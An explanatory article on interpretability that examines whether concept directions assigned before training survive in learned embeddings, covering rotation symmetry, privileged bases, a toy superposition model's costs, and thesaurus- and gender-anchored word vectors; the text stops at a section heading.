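# Whether predefined concept directions survive when embeddings are learned from data

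## What it means for a concept direction to survive training

A neural network computes with numbers, so it has to turn every input, such as a word, an image or a passage of text, into a list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does its task. Researchers who want to know where the embedding represents a concept, such as an animal's size, then have to search for it. Alternatively, they can choose the place before training by reserving a coordinate for size and training everything else around it. Whether that coordinate still represents size after training has to be tested by experiment, and the answer has several parts that people often confuse.

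### Vectors, directions and inner products

A list of *d* numbers defines a point in *d*-dimensional space and a vector, the arrow from the origin to that point. Each position in the list has its own axis. Together the axes form a basis, but they are only *d* of the infinitely many directions in the space.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If one vector has length 1, the inner product is how far the other extends along it. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is the usual measure of similarity between words.

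A concept direction is a direction along which a named concept varies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a representation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how much of its concept the input has. If the concepts outnumber the dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The hypothesis does not require a concept direction to lie along an axis.

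### Rotation freedom

In a two-dimensional space, the first axis could stand for size and the second for tameness. An elephant is large and not very tame, while a dog is small and tame. If we rotate all the points by 45 degrees and keep the axes fixed, each axis represents a mix of size and tameness.

| | Before | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| elephant | (4, 1) | (2.12, 3.54) |
| dog | (1, 4) | (−2.12, 3.54) |
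| inner product of the two | 4 + 4 = 8 | −4.5 + 12.5 = 8 |
| direction of size | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The inner product and both lengths are unchanged, but size and tameness are now each spread equally across both axes. The elephant and the dog have the same value on the second axis, although they differ in both concepts. The only change is that neither axis by itself corresponds to a particular concept. No information has been lost, and the inner product with the new size direction is still 4 for the elephant and 1 for the dog.

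Rotating any number of vectors together, in any number of dimensions, preserves their Gram matrix, the table of inner products between them. This matrix fixes the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, but not the orientation of the set as a whole. A loss that depends only on inner products therefore has the same value before and after the rotation, so training does not favor either orientation.

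Real word embeddings have this property. The widely used skip-gram version of word2vec gives each word a word vector and a context vector. It estimates how likely two words are to appear near each other from the inner product of one word's word vector and the other's context vector. Applying the same rotation to both sets of vectors leaves every estimate unchanged.

Rotation is one of many linear changes to a representation that the next layer's weights can cancel. Suppose that layer multiplies the representation *h* by a weight matrix *W*. If we replace *h* by *Mh*, where *M* is any invertible matrix (one whose effect another matrix, *M*⁻¹, undoes), and replace *W* by *WM*⁻¹, the product is still *Wh*, and every later step gets the same input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, conclude from this that it makes no sense to study the individual coordinates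 of a word embedding.

Unlike a rotation, a general invertible map changes angles. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, the embeddings fit the text exactly as well, but the elephant moves to (8, 1), the dog moves to (2, 4), and their cosine rises from 0.47 to 0.55. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) show in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that the losses of word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis all leave the choice of map open. They argue that when one set of embeddings beats another on a word similarity test, part of the difference may come from which of many equally good solutions the software happened to return. In 300 dimensions, the invertible maps have 90,000 free parameters, and rotations account for 44,850 of them.

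A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. In word2vec, the inner products can be identifiable even though the coordinates are not. A concept can therefore be perfectly readable from a representation whose axes are arbitrary.

Fixing some directions before training can close the gap without worsening the model's fit. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* that a common penalty on the length of the vectors removes the stretches but leaves the rotations. For a *K*-dimensional embedding, they instead pick *K* context vectors and hold them at chosen values that form an invertible matrix. They prove that this restricted model can fit any dataset as well as the free one, and that the remaining vectors then have no freedom left.

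If the *K* fixed vectors are the axes, the first coordinate of every word vector becomes its inner product with the first chosen context word, which measures how readily the two words occur together. This meaning is definite but much narrower than a concept such as size. If someone fixes more than *K* vectors, or requires hundreds of large animals to all score high on one axis, they have run out of free choices, and the data can contradict either requirement.

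### Privileged axes

The argument about *M* and *M*⁻¹ holds only if the next operation is a matrix multiplication, but many layers first apply an activation function to each unit (coordinate) separately. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It doesn't change the dog's original vector (1, 4), but it turns the rotated one, (−2.12, 3.54), into (0, 3.54). Rotating this back gives (2.5, 2.5), so the dog's size has risen from 1 to 2.5 and its tameness has fallen from 4 to 2.5. No single matrix applied later can undo this change for every input.

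In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible matrices, applied before a ReLU, can be offset on every input by another matrix applied after it. These are the matrices that only reorder the units and multiply them by positive numbers. They then tested a small image classifier by applying a random map to one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. The classifier lost much less accuracy when the map was a reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

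The same asymmetry appears in what units respond to. In a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Godfrey and colleagues counted the units that matched a human-named visual concept, and the count fell as they rotated the axes. When they trained a version without the ReLU at the output they were examining, rotation no longer lowered the count, though that version had far fewer matching units even before rotation. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, changed only the activation function in a set of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it. The representations tended to form discrete clusters arranged around the axes when the function was applied to each unit separately, but stayed continuous when it acted only on a vector's length.

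Axes that the architecture or training procedure sets apart in this way form a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it possible for concepts to align with the axes, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee they will.

In language models, training may favor particular axes even where the architecture does not. A transformer, the usual architecture, passes information between layers in a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. No activation function acts on that vector directly. According to *ARO* (2026), rotating it leaves a modern transformer's function exactly the same, provided the same rotation goes into the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained model with 200 million parameters, and the loss changed by less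 than it does between two random starting points for training. Before the rotation, though, a few coordinates held far more extreme values than arbitrary axes should produce. After ruling out other causes, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately. In a later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, small language models trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged axes in the residual stream, which supports their suspicion.

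In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how much meaning individual axes carry in 12 language models. They matched each of a set of linguistic features, from verb endings to the pleasantness of words, to the single unit that correlated with it best. On fresh examples, the models' own axes beat randomly rotated ones by 0.02 to 0.05 in correlation, depending on the kind of feature. The best rotation they found did far better than either in all 12 models. Training therefore favours the models' own axes a little, but it can't be relied on to make a chosen coordinate represent a chosen concept, such as coordinate 7 representing size.

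### Assigned directions and assigned slots

To keep a concept in a predefined direction, the training setup must deliberately break the rotational symmetry. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives one way to do this, which is to freeze the output matrix, because trainable weights can absorb a rotation of the residual stream but a frozen output matrix cannot. Another way is to add a loss term that refers to a particular coordinate. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained a colour autoencoder with a penalty that shrinks as the embeddings of examples labelled red approach the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Rotating all the embeddings changes the penalty, so this loss has a preferred orientation. Because people chose the coordinates before training, (1, 0, 0, 0) is an assigned direction.

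Several well-known systems fix less than that. In a concept bottleneck model, described in *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), training pushes each unit of one layer to match a named concept. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a large example, Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 labelled concepts whose activations a user can overwrite while the model runs. Each unit in such a system is an assigned slot, meaning that people fix its label (unit 512 is for size, say) but training determines the vector by which it affects later layers.

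Assigned directions and slots need different measurements. For an assigned direction, one can measure the angle between the chosen direction and the concept's direction after training. A slot has no chosen vector, so one can only test whether the unit still tracks the concept it is labeled with and what else it responds to.

### Four tests

"The concept stayed where it was put" can mean at least four things, and a system can satisfy one without another.

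| Test | What has to hold | Passing it while failing another |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Examples of the concept score high on its assigned direction or slot | Large animals score high on the size axis, but so do dangerous ones: no purity |
| Purity | The direction or slot carries nothing but its concept | The size axis tracks only size, but other coordinates hold a second copy: no containment |
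| Containment | The concept cannot be read from the rest of the representation | Size is on its axis and nowhere else, but later layers ignore that axis: no causal use |
| Causal use | Changing the coordinate changes the output as the concept's name predicts | Raising the size coordinate yields larger animals, but also wilder ones: no purity |

Failures of purity are also called leakage, because information beyond the named concept gets into that concept's unit or axis. Fraser and Wielopolski encountered leakage even though red took its assigned place in all 60 training runs. When they deleted that dimension from the model they examined, the model got cyan wrong as well as red.

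The usual tool for testing containment is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from a representation. A linear probe learns one weight per coordinate, adds up the weighted coordinates and predicts the concept if the total passes a threshold. The test is to remove the assigned coordinate and train the probe on the rest.

A successful probe shows that the concept is still present, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that it is gone, because the result depends on the kind of probe. Shi and colleagues analyze a case where two rare features share a single dimension. The best linear probe accounts for only half the variation in each feature, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it. Tests of purity are also limited, since researchers can rule out only the other concepts they thought to check. Even an accurate probe can't show that the coordinate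 has a causal effect on the output, which researchers have to test by changing the coordinate and observing the result.

These tests also help define three words that the literature uses loosely. A direction is *recovered* if the one found after training matches the one known or assigned beforehand, up to reordering and rescaling, and passes the placement and purity tests. The same definition applies to directions found by an analysis method such as a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. A direction is *distorted* if it still tracks its concept but has turned away from its known position or also tracks something else. It is *lost* if nothing at the assigned position or in the method's output still tracks the concept.

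An embedding can still encode a concept after the direction assigned to it is lost. In the two-dimensional example, the first axis was assigned to size. After the turn, it has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction of size and responds just as strongly to tameness, so the assigned direction is distorted. After a turn of 90 degrees, it would be lost. In both cases, a linear probe that uses both coordinates would still read every animal's size without error.

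## A small network that must compress known features

The loss added by fixing a concept's direction in advance is easiest to work out in a network small enough to solve exactly. Elhage and colleagues built one to demonstrate superposition, which means storing more features than a representation has dimensions. Its inputs are the features themselves, so we know exactly what it has to represent. In this model, giving one feature a chosen direction doesn't increase the loss, but keeping the other features off that direction multiplies the loss by seven.

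### The model

Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* with *m* rows and *n* columns compresses the input to a hidden vector *h* = *Wx*, which has only *m* numbers. Column *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, because *h* is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its feature's value. The network then tries to rebuild the input with the same matrix, transposed:

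*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The bias *b* is a list of trainable numbers, one added to each output. Training lowers the average of

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, a weight that the experimenter chooses.

The matrix *W*ᵀ*W* is the Gram matrix of the feature directions. For a single feature, the output is

*x*′ᵢ = ReLU( |*W*ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ )

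The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from other active features whose directions are not orthogonal to *W*ᵢ.

Elhage and colleagues explain that without the ReLU, a network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions, because the interference cancels the gain. A network with *m* dimensions therefore keeps the *m* most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU reduces the harm from interference because it sets every negative output to zero, the correct value for an absent feature.

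### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five features of unequal importance with *m* = 2. When the features were dense (never zero), the two most important ones got orthogonal directions and the model dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. If all five features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the pentagon is regular.

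Neighbouring vectors in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.31. All other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives the best lengths and biases for the limiting case where exactly one feature is active at a time. Each vector has length 1.17 and each bias is −0.28. The table shows the calculation for an input in which feature 1 is 1 and the others are zero.

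| Step | Feature 1 | Its two neighbours | The other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products with vectors of length 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| After the ReLU alone | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Inner products with vectors of length 1.17 | 1.37 | 0.42 | −1.11 |
| After a bias of −0.28 and the ReLU | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0 |

The ReLU alone removes the interference on the two far features. The negative bias removes most of the interference on the neighbours, and the extra length makes up for the signal that the bias subtracts. The neighbours' outputs are exactly zero when feature 1 has a value below 0.67, but the bias also makes the network output zero for feature 1 itself when its value is below 0.21.

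The arrangement fails when features occur together. If the features are numbered around the pentagon and features 1 and 3 are both set to 1, each nearly cancels the other, so both outputs are zero. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and receives interference from both, so the network outputs 0.56 for it. If all five features have the same value, their vectors add up to zero and the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input.

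This is why sparsity matters. With five features at 90% sparsity, 80% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, and the pentagon handles those well. If the features are dense, every input contains several that interfere with each other.

### Which features the network keeps

The trade-off is simplest with two features and one dimension. Shi and colleagues take features that are either on or off, each on with probability *p*. If the network stores only the first feature, it misses the second whenever the second is on, so the average error is *p*. If it stores them in opposite directions, it gets both wrong only when both are on, so the average error is 2*p*². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower average error whenever *p* is below one half.

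That threshold depends on the features' relative importance. Suppose the second feature counts a tenth as much as the first. Dropping it gives a loss of 0.1*p* and sharing gives a loss of 1.1*p*², so sharing is better only if *p* is below about 0.09. Elhage and colleagues varied importance and sparsity together in this two-feature model and found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, sharing a dimension and giving the feature its own dimension.

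"Toy Models of Superposition" also varied the sparsity of one feature in the pentagon. When that feature became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved toward it, until at some point the network stopped representing it and the other four formed two opposite pairs. The angle between two concepts can therefore depend on how common a third one is.

To measure how much room each feature takes, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

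*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature *i* itself. This is 1 for a feature that is orthogonal to all others, 1/2 for a member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for a corner of a regular pentagon. The values cannot add up to more than *m*. In *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features used nearly all of that total. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the total is reached exactly, the features split into groups that are orthogonal to one another, and each group spreads evenly over its own subspace. The pentagon is one such group.

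Correlation between features also affects their arrangement. According to Elhage and colleagues, the network places features that tend to occur together at right angles if there is room, and side by side if there isn't. If space is tighter still, the network stores only their sum, so neither feature has its own direction. Features that rarely occur together tend to end up in opposite directions.

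Real data contain many correlations at once. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of autoencoder to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. The names of the months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near "December". Interference between those two words is useful because a passage that contains one is more likely to contain the other.

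With 200 hidden dimensions, the words also formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Arrangements that exploit correlations need much shorter vectors than those that rely on the ReLU to filter interference, so the penalty favours them. Regular polygons therefore result from features being independent, and the best angles for real concepts will usually differ.

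### What fixed directions cost

None of these papers examines how much worse the network does if its directions are fixed in advance. This reference derives the answer below from the exact loss formula that Chen and colleagues proved for inputs with one active feature, with all five features given equal importance. For scale, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.333, and the regular pentagon has a loss of 0.0158.

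Requiring one feature to point in a chosen direction does not increase the minimum loss. The output depends on *W* only through the Gram matrix *W*ᵀ*W*, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Suppose *W*\* is the best unconstrained solution and feature 1 must point along (1, 0). Some rotation takes the first column of *W*\* to that direction. Applying it to all five columns gives a solution that meets the requirement and has the same loss.

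The same argument covers several directions. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or a mirror image. Fixing the directions of *k* features therefore leaves the lowest achievable loss unchanged exactly when some best solution already has the required angles between them. In the pentagon, fixing any two features at 72 or 144 degrees apart does not raise the loss. Fixing feature 1's length as well, by holding it at the vector (1, 0), would raise the loss because its best length is 1.17.

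Requiring two features to be at right angles changes the shape, because no two corners of a regular pentagon are 90 degrees apart. If one gap opens to 90 degrees, the other four shrink to about 67.5 degrees, and the cosine between neighbouring features across those gaps rises from 0.31 to 0.38. With the lengths and biases adjusted to suit, the loss is about 0.024, roughly 50% higher than before.

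Now suppose feature 1 must lie on the first axis and the other four must have no component along it. Those four then share a single dimension, which has room for one opposite pair. The network reproduces feature 1 and that pair without error. It must drop the remaining two features, and its best output for each is the average value, 0.1. The error on each dropped feature is then its variance, 1/15 − 0.01 = 0.0567, and the total loss is 0.113.

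| Requirement | Best arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Regular pentagon | 0.0158 |
| Feature 1 points along the first axis | The same pentagon, rotated | 0.0158 |
| Features 1 and 2 are orthogonal | Pentagon with one gap of 90 degrees | about 0.024 |
| Feature 1 has the first axis to itself | Feature 1 and one opposite pair, two features dropped | 0.113 |
| Features 1 and 2 each have an axis to themselves | Two features, three dropped | 0.170 |

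The placement, purity and containment tests distinguish these cases. In the rotated pentagon, feature 1 scores highest on its assigned axis, so it passes the placement test. If the features occur independently, it also passes the containment test, because its second coordinate is zero and so nothing outside the assigned axis carries information about it. But it fails the purity test, because on that axis its two neighbours score 0.31 times its value and the other two features score −0.81 times its value. Passing the purity test requires the arrangement in the fourth row of the table, which has a loss seven times as high.

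In this model, the data determine the angles between the feature directions but not the orientation of the whole set. People can choose the orientation without hurting the model's performance, but performance drops if they specify an angle that does not fit the data.

### How far the result reaches

A two-dimensional network overstates how much capacity is lost by reserving a dimension for one feature, because that dimension is half of the network. A network with 100 dimensions can store 200 features as opposite pairs, with one pair per dimension. If one feature gets a dimension to itself, the other 99 dimensions still hold 198 features, so the network loses only one of the 200. It loses one more for each additional reserved dimension, and reserving all 100 leaves room for only 100 features.

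The result on angles depends on using the same matrix to compress and to rebuild. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the toy model behaves so cleanly because training affects it only through the Gram matrix. If the output layer had its own matrix *V*, so that the output was ReLU(*V*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), a change to *V* could offset any invertible change to *W*, as in the word embeddings discussed earlier. For any two non-parallel features, some invertible change puts them at right angles, so the third row of the table would show no extra loss. Reserving a dimension would still increase the loss, because no invertible map can spread out four vectors that lie on one line. A penalty on the size of the weights would make the angles matter again.

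A ReLU on the hidden layer has the opposite effect, because it makes the axes special. Elhage and colleagues trained such a variant with ten features and five hidden units. At low sparsity, units responded to single features. As the features became sparser, more units responded to several. Without increasing the loss, people can still choose which unit holds which feature, but they can no longer choose an arbitrary direction.

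Even when a constraint does not raise the lowest achievable loss, training may not reach that loss. Elhage and colleagues had to train each two-dimensional model several times and keep the best result. Chen and colleagues trained the model on six features and saw the loss stall for long periods while the vectors formed a square or a pentagon. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.048 against 0.069), but they never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. The derivation above compares only the best solutions under each constraint, so it does not show whether a fixed direction makes the best solution harder or easier to reach.

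Features can share a unit even when the network has enough dimensions to give each its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened because random starting weights put several features on the same unit and a training penalty that favours sparse activity kept them there. They also report that the shapes features form depend on the loss. A variant with a quadratic loss tends to put many features into one large group, whereas the ReLU model forms small polygons.

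Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks, and suspect that the neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model. The model differs from a real network most in its input. The experimenter supplies each feature as a separate number and knows that it should get one direction. A language model has to extract its features from text, and Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some of them occupy several dimensions or follow a curve. A single assigned direction would not match the shape of such a feature, however the rest of the space is oriented.

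## Word vectors with dimensions assigned to thesaurus concepts and to gender

Word embeddings are a harder test of assigned directions than the toy model, because they are learned from ordinary text and nobody supplies the features. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use older methods such as GloVe and word2vec, which give each spelling one fixed vector, whereas a current language model computes a new vector for a word each time it occurs. In one of these experiments, researchers assigned all 300 dimensions of an embedding to concepts at once, then checked what each dimension had come to represent.

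### How GloVe learns word vectors

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced an algorithm of the same name that learns word vectors from a table of counts. The entry *X*ᵢⱼ is how often word *j* appears within a few words of word *i*. As in word2vec, each word has a word vector *w*ᵢ, a context vector *w̃*ᵢ and two bias numbers. Training minimises

*J* = Σᵢⱼ *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ) (*w*ᵢ·*w̃*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *b̃*ⱼ − log *X*ᵢⱼ)²

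The error for a pair is zero when the inner product plus the biases equals the logarithm of the count. The biases can capture how common each word is, so the inner product mostly reflects how much more often the two words occur together than their frequencies alone would predict. The weight *f* rises with the count up to a ceiling, which limits the influence of both rare and very common pairs. After training, each word's final vector is the sum of its word vector and its context vector.

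The loss depends on the vectors only through their inner products, so it has the rotation freedom described earlier.

### Assigning 300 dimensions to thesaurus concepts

To give every dimension a meaning, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, wrote a list of words for each one and added a penalty for listed words that score low on their own dimension. If *F*ₗ is the list for dimension *l*, the loss becomes

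*J* = Σᵢⱼ *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ) [ (*w*ᵢ·*w̃*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *b̃*ⱼ − log *X*ᵢⱼ)² + *k* ( Σ *g*(*w*ᵢ,ₗ) + Σ *g*(*w̃*ⱼ,ₗ) ) ]

The first inner sum covers every dimension *l* whose list contains word *i*, and the second does the same for word *j*. For a pair of unlisted words, both sums are empty and the loss is the original one. The function *g* is

*g*(*x*) = ½ e^(−2*x*) if *x* < 0.5, and 1/(4e*x*) otherwise

Before scaling, the penalty equals 3.7 when the coordinate is −1, 0.5 when it is 0 and 0.09 when it is 1. The size of its slope at those points is 7.4, 1 and 0.09, and this determines how hard training pushes the coordinate up. Training therefore pushes a listed word strongly if its value is negative and hardly at all if its value is already high. Şenel and colleagues scale the penalty by a constant *k*, which they set to 0.1.

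The penalty applies to particular coordinates, so rotating the embedding changes the loss. It directly encourages the embedding to pass only one of the four tests, placement.

The lists came from Roget's Thesaurus, which sorts English words into a tree of increasingly narrow categories. Şenel and colleagues worked down from the root and turned each branch into a group once it had fewer than 452 words. They dropped the smallest groups and a few others, leaving 300 with labels such as GOVERNMENT, FOOD and WARFARE.

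They then trained on 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia. The groups contain 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary, and each of these words belongs to two groups on average. The penalty therefore acts directly on about 33,000 of the 86 million coordinates in the word vectors.

### Whether the dimensions took on their concepts

To test whether people could make sense of the dimensions, Şenel and colleagues gave five participants a word-intrusion test. Each question showed four words with high values on one dimension and one with a low value, and the participant had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing gets 60 of 300 questions right. The participants averaged 85 correct answers on ordinary GloVe and 212 on the version with assigned dimensions. The lowest score on the assigned version was 170, well above the highest score on ordinary GloVe, 97.

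They also computed an automatic score for how well the top words of each dimension match the best-fitting of 110 word categories from a different source. The score rose from 29.2 to 65.2. Both tests measure whether a dimension's top words belong together, but not whether they belong to the concept assigned to that dimension. The evidence that they do comes from the word lists themselves.

Those lists also include many words that the penalty did not apply to. On the JUDGMENT dimension, "committee", "academy" and "article" rose along with words from its group, such as "award" and "review". The top words on the WARFARE dimension include "army", "soldiers" and "insurgency", none of which was in its group.

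The original GloVe term explains why. If "soldiers" appears near the same words as the listed words for warfare, its inner products with the context vectors have to be similar to theirs. The context vectors extend in every direction of the space, so words with similar inner products with all of them must have similar vectors, and therefore similar values on every axis, including the one assigned to warfare.

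The same mechanism can bring in the wrong words. The top word on the TASTE dimension was "polish", which fits in the sense of refinement. But the vocabulary is in lower case, so the nationality has the same vector, and "kraków", "katarzyna" and "warsaw" were also in the top twenty. The list also includes the names of three archaeological cultures, "przeworsk", "cucuteni" and "plaquemine", probably because of the word "culture".

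TASTE therefore passes the placement test, because words about taste score high on it, but fails the purity test. Şenel and colleagues had to search for such examples and describe most dimensions as much cleaner. This failure is hard to avoid when each spelling has only one vector. If "polish" scores high on TASTE, so does every word that GloVe places close to it, unless that word's other neighbours pull it away.

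### Assigning the dimensions during or after training

The penalty barely changed the embedding's performance. Şenel and colleagues compared the penalty with a simpler approach. They took a finished GloVe embedding, averaged the vectors of the words in each thesaurus group, and used each word's inner products with the 300 averages as its new coordinates.

| Measure | Ordinary GloVe | Penalty during training | Projection after training |
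|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interpretability score | 29.2 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| Word similarity (correlation with human ratings) | 0.552 | 0.579 | 0.252 |
| Semantic analogies (% correct) | 78.94 | 79.96 | 12.35 |
| Grammatical analogies (% correct) | 64.12 | 63.52 | 19.70 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (% correct) | 72.62 | 78.31 | 77.28 |

Accuracy on all analogies together was nearly the same, at 70.99% for ordinary GloVe and 71.15% with the penalty. The gain in word similarity is an average over 13 sets of word pairs. It may come from the thesaurus, since the penalty raises a group's word vectors and context vectors along the same axis, which makes the group's members more alike. The size of the gain in sentiment accuracy is unclear because another comparison in the same paper gives ordinary GloVe 77.3% instead of 72.6%.

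Projection after training gave equally interpretable dimensions but ruined performance on analogies, which Şenel and colleagues attribute to a distortion of the space. Projection replaces each vector *x* by *Cx*, where the rows of *C* are the 300 averages. This distorts the space because the averages of different groups overlap, since averaging many word vectors cancels much of what distinguishes them and keeps what they have in common. If the averages were orthogonal and equally long, *C* would only rotate, reflect and rescale the space, and every cosine would stay the same.

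As a two-dimensional example, suppose the averages of two groups are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The projection moves the elephant from the earlier example from (4, 1) to (4, 3.8), and the dog from (1, 4) to (1, 3.2). Their cosine rises from 0.47 to 0.87, because the projection stretches the direction that the two averages share and shrinks the one in which they differ. In 300 dimensions the same thing happens to every pair of words, and the analogy test relies on the distances between words. To complete "man is to king as woman is to", the test computes king − man + woman and finds the nearest word.

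The sentiment result supports this explanation. A classifier learns its own weight for each coordinate, so it can compensate for an invertible map. Its accuracy after projection was close to its accuracy with the other embeddings, which suggests that the projection kept most of the information. But when Şenel and colleagues projected onto 300 randomly chosen words instead, accuracy fell to 52%, close to chance, probably because the map had shrunk some directions too much for the classifier to use them.

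The penalty avoids most of this damage because the GloVe term stays in the loss. Training can reduce the penalty somewhat by rotating the embedding, which leaves the GloVe term unchanged. It then has to balance any further reduction against a worse fit to the word counts.

A follow-up by the same group shows this trade-off at higher settings of the penalty. In *Learning interpretable word embeddings via bidirectional alignment of dimensions with semantic concepts*, Şenel, Şahinuç and colleagues (2022) applied the method to word2vec and assigned a different concept to each end of a dimension, so 300 dimensions could hold 600 concepts. They took the concepts from either Roget's Thesaurus or WordNet, a database of word meanings. The two concepts on a dimension could be unrelated or opposites, such as good and bad.

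One version assigns one dimension to gender and the other 299 to pairs of WordNet concepts. The table compares this version, at two settings of the penalty weight, with ordinary word2vec. The interpretability score is for the positive ends of the dimensions.

| | Ordinary word2vec | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 12.8 | 36.9 | 54.3 |
| Word similarity | 0.607 | 0.606 | 0.489 |
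| Semantic analogies (%) | 79.9 | 79.1 | 73.3 |
| Grammatical analogies (%) | 67.6 | 66.6 | 45.6 |

At the low weight, assigning the concepts barely lowers the embedding's test scores. At the high weight, it forces words into positions that don't fit the text, and scores on both similarity and grammatical analogies fall. Rotating a finished word2vec embedding to make its dimensions easier to read was less effective, scoring only 18.6 on the same interpretability measure, although that method didn't have a thesaurus to use.

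### Reserving one dimension for gender

None of the thesaurus experiments tested containment, which is whether a concept is encoded only in its assigned dimension. This matters when people want to remove a concept, because deleting its dimension works only if the rest of the vector doesn't also encode the concept. Gender was the concept people usually tried to remove. Word embeddings trained on news or Wikipedia place "programmer" closer to male words and "nurse" closer to female ones, and a system that screens job applications could pick up these associations.

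Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, tried to put gender in the last coordinate of each GloVe vector and keep it out of the others. They named the result GN-GloVe. If *w*ᵍ is the last coordinate and *w*ᵃ is the rest of the vector, the loss has three parts:

*J* = *J*_G + 0.8 *J*_D + 0.8 *J*_E

*J*_D = −| Σ_male *w*ᵍ − Σ_female *w*ᵍ |

*J*_E = Σ_neutral (*v*·*w*ᵃ)²

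*J*_G is the ordinary GloVe loss. *J*_D falls as the last coordinate further separates words that are male by definition, such as "waiter", from words that are female by definition, such as "waitress". Zhao and colleagues restricted every coordinate to the range from −1 to 1 because training could otherwise lower *J*_D without limit.

*J*_E is a containment penalty, which the thesaurus method lacks. At the start of each pass through the data, Zhao and colleagues computed *v*, the average difference between the members of male–female word pairs in the unreserved coordinates. The penalty pushes the inner product of *v* and each gender-neutral word's vector toward zero. But *v* is a single direction, so the penalty doesn't affect gender information that lies along other directions.

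The reserved coordinate clearly separated the defining words. It also reflected stereotypes, placing "doctor" and "housekeeper" on different sides. Zhao and colleagues tested their embedding, GN-GloVe, on puzzles that asked which of four word pairs was most like "he–she". One of the four was a stereotype such as "doctor–nurse". GN-GloVe chose the pair that differs in gender by definition 97.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for GloVe. On 40 puzzles with pairs not used in training, the figures were 75% and 57.5%.

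The evidence that gender stayed within its assigned coordinate was weaker. The average projection of occupation words onto the difference between "he" and "she" fell by only 35%, from 0.080 to 0.052. Zhao and colleagues also used the embeddings in a system that works out which noun a pronoun refers to. With GloVe, the system scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that match gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. With GN-GloVe, the gap was 20.5 points, and removing the gender coordinate reduced it to 16.1. The system could also have learned stereotypes from its own training text, so the remaining gap doesn't prove that the other coordinates still carry gender.

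### Gonen and Goldberg's test

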